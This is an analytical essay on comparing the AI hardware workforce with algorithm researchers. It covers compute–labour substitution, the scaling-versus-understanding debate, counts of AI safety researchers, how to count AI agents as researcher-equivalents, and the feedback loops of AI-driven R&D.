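The middle value of 5 counts only the AI share of chip R&D, which is too strict because engineers working on phone chips can improve manufacturing processes that AI chips also use. Counting everyone in chip R&D raises the worldwide estimate of hardware developers to between 200,000 and 780,000, the ratio to about 6, and the value of an extra researcher to about 22 times that of an extra hardware developer. But this version divides the progress among all of these developers and then values only the part that AI uses, so it gives no credit for better phones, cars and scientific computers. It suits a funder who cares only about AI, but undervalues chip work for anyone who cares about computing in general.

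Engineers also need equipment, and a new chip design reaches customers only when a factory has room to make it. The estimates from Bloom and colleagues include this equipment because they start from total R&D spending, so their λ of 1 applies when a company adds people and equipment together. An engineer added without new equipment would contribute less, which raises the relative value of an algorithm researcher unless researchers face a similar shortage.

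Pay and skill differ between the two groups and within them. Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing spending by a wage partly corrects for this, since less talented recruits earn less and so count for less, whereas a head count counts everyone equally. The differences in AI research may be large. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but an average effect for "one more researcher" clearly hides a lot of variation between individuals.

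Pay matters directly to a funder because if an algorithm researcher costs four times as much as a chip engineer, the researcher's fivefold advantage per person shrinks to 1.25-fold per dollar.

Finally, algorithm researchers need compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90 percent. If a lab hires more researchers without buying more chips, each has less compute. In Douglas and Verstyuk's equation, 1 percent more researchers with the same compute produce 0.8 percent more output. If labour's share is a third, as in the cost estimate above, they produce about 0.3 percent more. That would reduce the middle value of 5 to between 1.6 and 4, not counting any similar reduction for chip engineers who share equipment.

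### Whether researchers can replace compute

How far a lab can make up for scarce compute with more or better research labour is a matter of dispute. The debate usually starts from this formula:

research output = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs and the output start at 1, and the weights of 0.5 are an assumption. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and adding researchers to a fixed amount of compute can raise output only up to a ceiling. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes one like Douglas and Verstyuk's, which has no ceiling, although each additional researcher adds less than the last.

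Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that ρ is negative. According to Forethought, they acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research and used American manufacturing as an example. A study of factories by Oberfield and Raval implies a ρ of about −0.4 for that sector. With that value, unlimited research labour could speed up software progress to only about six times its starting pace. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the starting pace.

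Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons. Factory studies usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, so they provide little evidence about much larger changes. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whatever they have plenty of. AI researchers can also economise on compute in ways that a factory can't, for example by designing experiments better, stopping them early or running them on small models. And when algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.

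A sceptic can reply that small experiments aren't enough and that the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models. Forethought answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer of these experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but it doesn't show how much faster progress would have been with more large experiments. Forethought also relies on its judgement that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, and admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

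Direct evidence from AI labs hasn't settled how far compute can replace researchers' labour. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe that estimate as inconclusive. The difficulty is partly in how to define the price of compute. A unit of compute has become cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a lab that buys much more of it per researcher seems to be replacing labour with compute. But an experiment at the scale of the newest models has become more expensive, so the same purchases can also mean that researchers need more and more compute to do their work.

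For the workforce ratio, the dispute matters less than it seems. The formula gives the following changes in research output when a lab adds researchers and keeps its compute fixed:

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times as much | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 6 | 32 | no ceiling |

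Doubling the number of researchers raises output by about 40 percent whichever side is right. The disagreement matters only when labour grows by a factor of ten or more, which is hard to achieve by hiring people but might happen if AI systems did the research. For hiring decisions, the weights matter more than ρ. If labour had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, doubling it at ρ = 0 would raise output by 74 percent.

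### How much compute growth comes from better chips

The marginal-worker formula credits hardware developers only with improvements in chips, not with all growth in compute. The distinction matters because, at the rates Shulman gave Patel in 2023, most growth in training compute came from higher spending. Training compute doubled 2.5 times a year, a nearly sixfold increase. Spending accounted for 2 of those doublings, enough to quadruple compute, and better chips for 0.5, enough to raise it by about 40 percent.

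A more recent figure supports the same conclusion, although it covers the supply of chips rather than training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold annual growth, which is 1.7 doublings a year. If that figure measures total computing power, and if chips still improve at the 2023 rate, about 70 percent of the growth came from buying more chips.

Douglas and Verstyuk find that the growth of computing power in the American economy as a whole came almost entirely from falling prices, since investment rose only modestly and old machines lost their value quickly. Chip engineers deserve nearly all the credit for the growth of compute over most of that history, but in recent AI training most of the credit belongs to the companies that paid for more chips and the production workers who made them.

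Crediting hardware developers with all 2.5 doublings would cut the middle value for an extra researcher from 5 to 1. It would also overstate what an extra developer contributes, because another chip designer can improve the next generation of chips but has little influence on whether a lab doubles its budget.

The two sources aren't completely separate, because better chips encourage spending by making large training runs more worthwhile. Spending also can't keep growing at that pace for long. Patel recalled an estimate that GPT-4 cost around $50 million to train, and a budget of that size would reach about $50 billion in five years if it doubled every six months. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit compute. If budget growth slowed to a doubling every two years, better chips would account for half of the growth in training compute,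 even if they improved no faster than before.

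## Judging whether the ratio shows more effort on scaling than on understanding

People can also use the workforce ratio to argue about what the AI field values. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Far more people make AI hardware than research AI algorithms.
2. Making hardware is work on scaling.
3. Researching algorithms is work on understanding.
4. So the field puts more effort into scaling than into understanding.

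The opening claim is much more plausible if factory workers count, as they should in a measure of the labour that goes into scaling. The American ratio was about one to one when only developers were counted on both sides.

The assumptions that hardware means scaling and that algorithm research means understanding are only partly true.

### What the two groups work on

A lot of hardware work serves scaling, but the same chips also run experiments to find out why models fail. Cheaper computing lets people outside the big labs study models they couldn't afford before. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of BERT, an influential language model. Many small university labs thought it was out of reach when it came out, but it now runs on a laptop.

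Algorithm researchers can improve a method without knowing why it works. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) noted that researchers still had a limited understanding of why deep learning works, and thought this partly explained why so little of the field's expertise was written down, which made experienced people especially valuable.

Sometimes the same line of research serves both scaling and understanding. In 2022, Hoffmann and co-authors published the Chinchilla rule that Shulman mentioned, which increases model size and data in equal proportion. It replaced a 2020 rule by Kaplan and co-authors that favoured bigger models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, other researchers later found that the earlier rule was wrong because Kaplan's team had used small models, left some parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) out of the count,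 and kept one training setting constant. Hoffmann's team made scaling more efficient and the later researchers explained a mistake, but a head count of algorithm researchers would include both groups without distinguishing between them.

### The case that ideas are short of people

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) to describe cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

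Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the usual method for training them, in 1963 and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the kind of network that later transformed image recognition. Even so, most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction. Hooker largely blames the processors of the time, which handled instructions one at a time and often had to wait for data from memory. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications. Graphics processors can do these in parallel, but engineers had developed those processors for video games and animation. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats in images. A year later another team did it with two cores and four graphics processors.

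Hooker thinks specialised AI chips make the lottery worse. Capsule networks, for instance, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard neural networks. When she wrote, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so companies designed chips for methods they expected to last.

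This argument is hard to test, as Hooker admits, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks might have disappointed on any hardware. Her argument also doesn't imply that people should move from chips to algorithms, because unusual ideas may need unusual hardware that somebody has to design. Someone who agrees with her could want more chip designers as well as more researchers, and might even want a higher workforce ratio.

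There is better evidence that access to hardware affects who does the research. Ahmed and Wahed analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Graphics processors were unexpectedly successful in a 2012 image-recognition contest, which Ahmed and Wahed treated as a turning point. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group would otherwise have published. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than estimated, elite universities published 40 more, and universities ranked 201 to 300 in the world published 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of this to a "compute divide". Their results don't show whether the field lost good ideas as a result.

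Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, made a similar case more recently. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because they knew that more data and compute would give them a better model. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

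Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem is that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He said, crediting the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. Evolution might explain that, since it gave humans very good vision, but it is less likely to explain how quickly people learn mathematics and programming. Sutskever therefore suspects that human learning follows some principle that AI research is missing.

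Patel asked how a smaller lab with 50 ideas would know which one was the next transformer, since the original became famous only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed about the history but said that researchers don't need the largest computers to show that an idea works. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

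He has an interest in being right, because SSI has raised $3 billion to pursue different ideas with less money than its largest rivals. So does Hooker. Fortune (2026) describes her company, Adaption Labs, as a bet against the industry's prevailing view of scale.

Sutskever says that scaling led everyone to do the same thing. Even if he is right, the workforce ratio is poor evidence for it, because a lab could lower the ratio by hiring a thousand more algorithm researchers and setting them all to work on the same approach.

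### The case that compute deserves more people

The opposite view is that the field needs a large hardware workforce. Its best-known source is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that researchers keep building their own expertise into AI systems, but general methods that use more computation keep outperforming those systems. He called such methods "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Economist Writing Every Day's *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026) describes how brute-force search on specialised hardware beat chess programs that relied on human knowledge of the game.

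Saphra and colleagues checked the lesson against the history of machine translation. In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed that each doubling of his system's training text improved it by about the same amount, up to more than a trillion words. Other researchers spent years trying to improve such systems with knowledge of grammar and meaning. Google's system was still essentially a lookup table of phrases when the company retired it.

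But neural networks then abruptly replaced this whole family of methods, which had seemed unbeatable for about a decade. Scale had decided which system won while everyone used similar methods, but the new method changed what was worth scaling. Small groups could also catch up. In 2013 an academic team with modest hardware convincingly won a competition for translation into English, helped by unusually efficient software. Saphra and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep exploring methods that might scale well on future hardware.

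Results since Sutton's essay have mostly supported his view. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* concludes that scaling "has clearly worked" over the past five years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and this has held while models grew about a millionfold. The report warns that the pattern could break down at untested scales and predicts technical scores, not usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the pattern predicted.

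Hooker replied in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that another of her examples has 4.5 percent as many parameters as the model it beats. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. These are fair examples of algorithmic progress, but the number of parameters is only part of scale. A developer can still use a lot of compute on a small model by training it on far more text than an older, larger model was trained on.

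Sutton's argument doesn't justify any particular ratio either. Inventing the general methods he recommends is algorithm research. His advice is about which methods to look for, and a field could follow it with one chip worker per researcher or with ten.

### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

The third view is that the ratio can't show what the field prefers, because a lot of algorithm research exists to make scaling work. The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and co-authors tried to identify the inventions that made language models more efficient.

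The researchers began with a small transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced. All the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

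The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 = about 3,400

The factor of 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, the 3.7 from switching to the Chinchilla rule, and the 2.6 from everything else the researchers included. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of the gain when it is measured in doublings, and both help a lab more if it has more compute.

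*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the difference with a straight line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

An invention that raises b increases every lab's capability by the same amount, while one that raises k helps labs with larger compute budgets more. Suppose k is 1, b is 0 and the logarithm is to base 10. A lab with 100 units of compute then has a capability of 2, and a lab with 10,000 units has 4. Raising b by 1 takes them to 3 and 5. Raising k to 1.5 instead takes them to 3 and 6, so the larger lab gains twice as much as the smaller one. The main estimate of algorithmic progress in the Rosetta Stone paper assumes that all inventions raise b, and Gundlach's results contradict that assumption.

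In the appendix to their study, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a lab has enough compute to use them. The simplest rule of this kind sets capability equal to the smaller of two numbers, one for algorithms and one for compute. With algorithms at 4 and compute at 10, doubling the algorithms raises capability from 4 to 8. Doubling them again raises it only to 10, and further algorithm research then adds no capability until the lab buys more chips.

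Cunningham and colleagues overstate the evidence when they treat it as conclusive that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales. Gundlach's largest model had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond anything the team trained. A better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The total of about 3,400 is also well short of the 22,000 that an earlier study estimated for the same period. The experiments leave out data selection and everything invented after 2023, including most of the work on reasoning models. However, the gap between 7.9 and 29 was measured, and it is enough to show that at least one major invention became more valuable with scale.

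Algorithm research is hard to classify as work on understanding because it can also serve scaling. The transformer came from algorithm researchers, and most of its benefit went to labs that scaled it up. Chip workers would also have achieved much less without it, since on Gundlach's figures a lab still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much compute for the same result. When each group's work makes the other's more valuable, the number of people in each doesn't show which kind of work the field prefers.

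The experiments also bear on Sutskever's claim that modest computers are enough to test ideas. The transformer beat the LSTM even at small scale, so a small lab could have seen that it was better, though not how valuable it would become. Gundlach and his co-authors point out that another invention might look worse than existing methods at small scale and outperform them only at large scale. A small lab would probably discard it.

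Small labs may even have benefited more from chip makers' work than from algorithm researchers'. At the smallest budgets Gundlach's team considered, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient, while Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement over ten years. Much research on why models work is done on small budgets, so hardware workers may have contributed more to it than the ratio suggests.

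### Sorting researchers by task

To find out how much effort goes into understanding, a forecaster should exclude chip workers and group algorithm researchers by task. Five tasks cover most of the field, and a sixth, finding new principles, is needed because it can also count as understanding.

| Task | Example | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | the Chinchilla rule | scaling |
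| Data | choosing better training text | scaling |
| Evaluation | testing what a model can do | either |
| Interpretability | finding out how a model reaches its answers | understanding why methods work or fail |
| Theory | explaining mathematically why training works | understanding why methods work or fail |
| New learning methods | capsule networks | understanding, as new principles |

Evaluation is the hardest work to classify as scaling or understanding. Saphra and colleagues point out that a good measure of quality can also serve as a training signal, so a researcher who improves one may be helping a lab to scale. Another researcher might use the same measure to discover that a model had memorised the test. The best solution is to calculate the share of understanding twice, with and without evaluation. In a hypothetical lab of 100 researchers, 40 might work on training efficiency, 20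 on data, 20 on evaluation, 10 on interpretability, 5 on theory and 5 on new learning methods. The last three groups count as understanding and make up 20 percent of the researchers, or 40 percent with evaluation included.

A forecaster can apply these categories to published research by reading a random sample of papers. If 20 papers in a sample of 200 were about interpretability or theory, the share would be 10 percent, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Two people should sort the papers separately, because their disagreements show how much the result depends on judgement. This method misses unpublished work at companies, which probably leans towards efficiency and data, since companies have most reason to keep those results secret. The research categories in lab job postings can help fill the gap, though the earlier caution about vacancies still applies.

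### Technical AI safety as a partial count

A count by task already exists for one group of researchers, those who work on technical AI safety. Technical AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and it excludes policy work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on it in 2025, up from about 300 in an estimate made three years earlier.

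The author listed 70 organisations, including companies, nonprofits and university groups. For each one, the author looked at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made what the post calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents. The guesses add up to 629, or 604 without three organisations that have closed. (The table itself gives a total of 645, but its rows don't add up to that.)

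The table assigns each organisation to one category. Adding up the active ones gives the following:

| Category | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29) |
| Evaluation | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) |
| Theory, including the foundations of agents | 12 | Dovetail Research (5) |
| Everything else | 370 | Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) |

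Interpretability and theory account for 134 people, or 22 percent of the total, and adding evaluation would raise the share to 39 percent. These shares are rough because each organisation is placed in a single category. For example, all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and none of the 30 at Google DeepMind do, although the author mentions that DeepMind has an interpretability team.

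The total is probably too low. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and the author acknowledged that the estimates for DeepMind and Anthropic could be too low and that the method misses people who work on safety only part of the time. Another reader noticed that the new estimates for past years were higher than the old ones, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current figure, or between about 900 and 1,200. The author replied that much of the change came from adding organisations and assuming that each had always been its present size, so the second reader's correction is best treated as an upper limit.

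Dividing 604 by the worldwide estimate of 33,000 to 131,000 algorithm researchers gives 0.5 to 1.8 percent. This does not measure the share of AI research that goes into understanding, because safety research and research on understanding only partly overlap. Some safety researchers guard systems against attack or build safeguards that should work even if nobody understands the model. Some safety research also improves products. Gundlach and his co-authors list constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles, among methods that make models more useful without making training more efficient.

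A mathematician who studies why deep learning works, or a linguist who tests how well a language model handles grammar, is working on understanding but probably doesn't appear in the safety count. Universities may well have more such people than the 134 in the table. A forecaster should therefore use the safety figures only for the organisations they cover, and use a sample of papers to estimate how many people work on understanding elsewhere, without counting published safety researchers a second time.

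## Including AI systems that do research in the count

The counts so far include people but not AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

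A head count misses this growth completely, because a lab can move chips from customers' requests to its own agents without hiring anyone.

Agents have taken over more of the work in software than in chip making. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicted this order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI labs can observe their own staff and generate the data they need to automate it. Chip engineering is more varied, and much of it relies on specialised knowledge that experts outside the labs pass on to apprentices. It also needs physical experiments, such as trying a new manufacturing step on real wafers, whereas an agent can often find out within minutes whether a program works.

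### What the labs report

Anthropic published two figures in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Its AI model Claude was also "leading" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that the second figure uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, of which these matter most:

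- Level 3, "collaborates": AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
- Level 4, "leads": AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- Level 5: AI works with no human involvement.

Over 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The 26 percent figure describes how Anthropic's staff and Claude divide the work, not how much faster it goes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the figure on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that labs have no standard method.

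A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that having AI changes what work a company does, a problem that better ratings wouldn't fix. If agents write a thousand test programs that nobody would have written by hand, AI's share of the work goes up but the researchers save no time.

OpenAI's figures measure how much AI its researchers use. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. One in ten used more than $7,000, so a small group of heavy users may account for much of the total. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure, so the figures cover many more people than the algorithm researchers counted earlier.

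In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last, because after a year of it the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million of computation a day. The growth has been uneven. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced OpenAI's chart, which shows about $50 a day in April, $150 in June, little change until July, and then a steep climb to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If the new model costs more to use, part of the increase in spending comes from higher prices rather than more work.

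The two companies' agent counts can't be compared directly. Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees by the autumn, according to the earlier calculation. If its 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would work about 24 workdays for every day an employee works, compared with 3.1 at OpenAI. The companies probably define a running agent differently.

### Converting agents into researcher-equivalents

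To put agents and people in the same unit, a forecaster can estimate researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that replaces one human researcher's output on stated tasks:

researcher-equivalents = agents × tasks per agent per week × (hours replaced per task − share needing correction × hours per correction) ÷ 40

Only useful tasks that a researcher would otherwise have done should count. The 40 is the number of hours in a working week.

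OpenAI reports that, in the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the number of useful tasks per agent. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 45 an hour for each of 30,000 agents, but a decision may be a tiny step in a task.

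The example below therefore uses invented values for everything except the number of agents and the share needing correction, which is rounded to half.

| | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Useful tasks per agent per week | 2 | 10 |
| Human time replaced per task | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Share needing correction | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Human time per correction | 1 hour | 1 hour |
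| Net time saved per agent per week | 1 hour | 55 hours |
| Researcher-equivalents | 750 | about 41,000 |

The same 30,000 agents do the work of 750 researchers or of 41,000. Two checks suggest that the answer is somewhere in between.

The generous case requires an implausible amount of human attention. Agents would complete 300,000 tasks a week, and people would correct half of them. At an hour each, the corrections would take 150,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 3,750 people, or most of Anthropic's staff. The case would be plausible only if corrections took much less than an hour.

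The cautious case looks too expensive. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer whose 100 agents cost about $13,000 each a month, or $3,000 with cheaper settings. At those prices, 30,000 agents would cost $90 million to $390 million a month. If they replaced only 750 researchers, Anthropic would pay at least $120,000 a month for each researcher replaced. A lab pays less than the public price to run its own models, but the difference would have to be very large to make this worthwhile.

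Counting AI agents as researchers can change the workforce ratio a lot. The American example had 25,000 AI hardware developers and 22,000 algorithm researchers, a ratio of 1.1. The ratio stays at 1.1 if the agents add the equivalent of 750 algorithm researchers, but falls to 0.4 if they add the equivalent of 41,000.

However, the human count excluded people who mainly write infrastructure code or run other people's experiments, so the same rule should apply to agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering and research, and much of agents' work is engineering. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output in August. If just a tenth of the work in the generous case went into developing new methods, agents would add about 4,100 researcher-equivalents and the ratio would be close to 1. Until labs publish better data, agents should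 have their own line in the calculation, with the assumptions beside it.

### Why more agents don't mean equally faster research

An agent count also needs the name of the model, because a better model does more with the same computation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this formula:

effective AI labour = compute used to run agents × capability^γ

They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Older research implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so each additional point on the index makes the same compute worth 16 to 35 percent more labour. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so it would supply between 11 and 120 times as much labour from the same compute. The range is this wide because γ is so uncertain.

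More labour still doesn't speed up research in proportion, because the steps that AI can't do take as long as before. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports, for example, that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

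Estimates of the speed-up from AI differ a lot. Anthropic's staff reported becoming about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR also examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026 and, according to Globaia's summary, found that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

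AI speeds up overall AI progress less than it speeds up individual workers, but people disagree about how much less. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that progress would double if every researcher worked about five times as fast. Making researchers five times as fast also differs from hiring five times as many, because extra people can't shorten a series of experiments that each depend on the last. Forecasters who use researcher-equivalents should therefore state whether agents act as additional researchers or make existing ones faster.

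### Agents in chip design and manufacturing

No comparable figures have been found for the number of agents working at chip companies such as Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, or for the share of their engineering that AI leads. A forecaster who adds agents to the algorithm side but none to the hardware side will make the ratio too low if chip designers also use agents heavily.

Some workers at hardware companies probably use AI agents too. Nvidia's many software engineers can use the same kind of coding agents as an AI lab. Circuit designers also work on computers, though they wait much longer to find out whether a finished chip works. Agents can replace much less of the work of a factory operator or maintenance technician.

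Chip workers also increase the supply of agents, because each new chip can run more of them. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. Some hardware labour therefore adds research labour to the other side of the ratio.

### Three feedback loops

If AI does enough of the work of improving AI, each improvement can help produce the next. Forethought describes three feedback loops of this kind. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the R&D work of chip companies and their suppliers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots take over production labour, including mining the materials and building the factories.

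| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | about 50 percent |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make new chips | about 65 percent |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80 percent |

The last column gives Forethought's very rough estimates for each loop alone, assuming that AI has taken over all of the loop's work and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. The slowest loop has the highest estimated chance because robots that can build every part of the supply chain can also build more robots, so doubling their number doubles what they build. This isn't guaranteed for software, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

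Because of these delays, a lab benefits from better algorithms sooner than from better chips. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and doubles the efficiency of its algorithms. Once it has trained a new model, it can do as much as it could have done with 200,000 chips before. Some improvements arrive even sooner, because adjusting an existing model takes less time than training a new one. If Nvidia instead designs a chip that is twice as fast, the lab gains nothing until it has bought and installed the new chips.

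This delay matters less when the stock of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, about 60 percent of it is less than a year old. A new design could therefore account for most of the world's AI compute within about a year of replacing the old one in production, although developing it and preparing the factories would take more time.

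The order in which AI automates the two fields also affects what a count of human workers means. If AI takes over software research years before chip R&D, the number of human algorithm researchers could stay flat or fall while the amount of research grows. The ratio of human chip workers to human algorithm researchers would then rise even though more effort was going into algorithms.

### Whether the loops can sustain themselves

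Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or compute. They express the condition as a product:

returns to research effort × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The index rises by 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. With returns of about 1, each point has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. If the fourfold uplift reported at Anthropic built up over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was about 9 percent a point. Reaching 15 percent would have required roughly a twelvefold uplift. METR's survey figures imply only 2 to 4 percent a point.

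However, the result depends on the assumed returns. If algorithms are improving 10-fold a year, the highest of the rates discussed earlier, returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent. The 9 percent figure would then exceed the threshold, but the survey figures still wouldn't.

In the formula for effective AI labour, the gain per point equals γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running agents. Even with γ at 0.3, a lab would have to spend half its research budget on agents for the gain to reach 15 percent. No lab publishes that share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

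Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The acceleration might be brief, however. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the total cost.

The chip production loop also faces physical limits. An engineer who develops AI tools for a chip factory guesses that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow by only 17 or 18 percent a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14 percent. Engineers have to run real wafers to find faults, and wafers take months to pass through thousands of steps. A new factory takes two to four years to build and needs lithography machines that ASML can make only slowly. Robots would add little, because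 machines already do most of the work in advanced factories except maintenance and repair.

This is one person's estimate, and it covers the number of chips rather than their design. It is compatible with Forethought's view that chip production will be the last loop to start, since the two differ mainly on what happens after the first few years.
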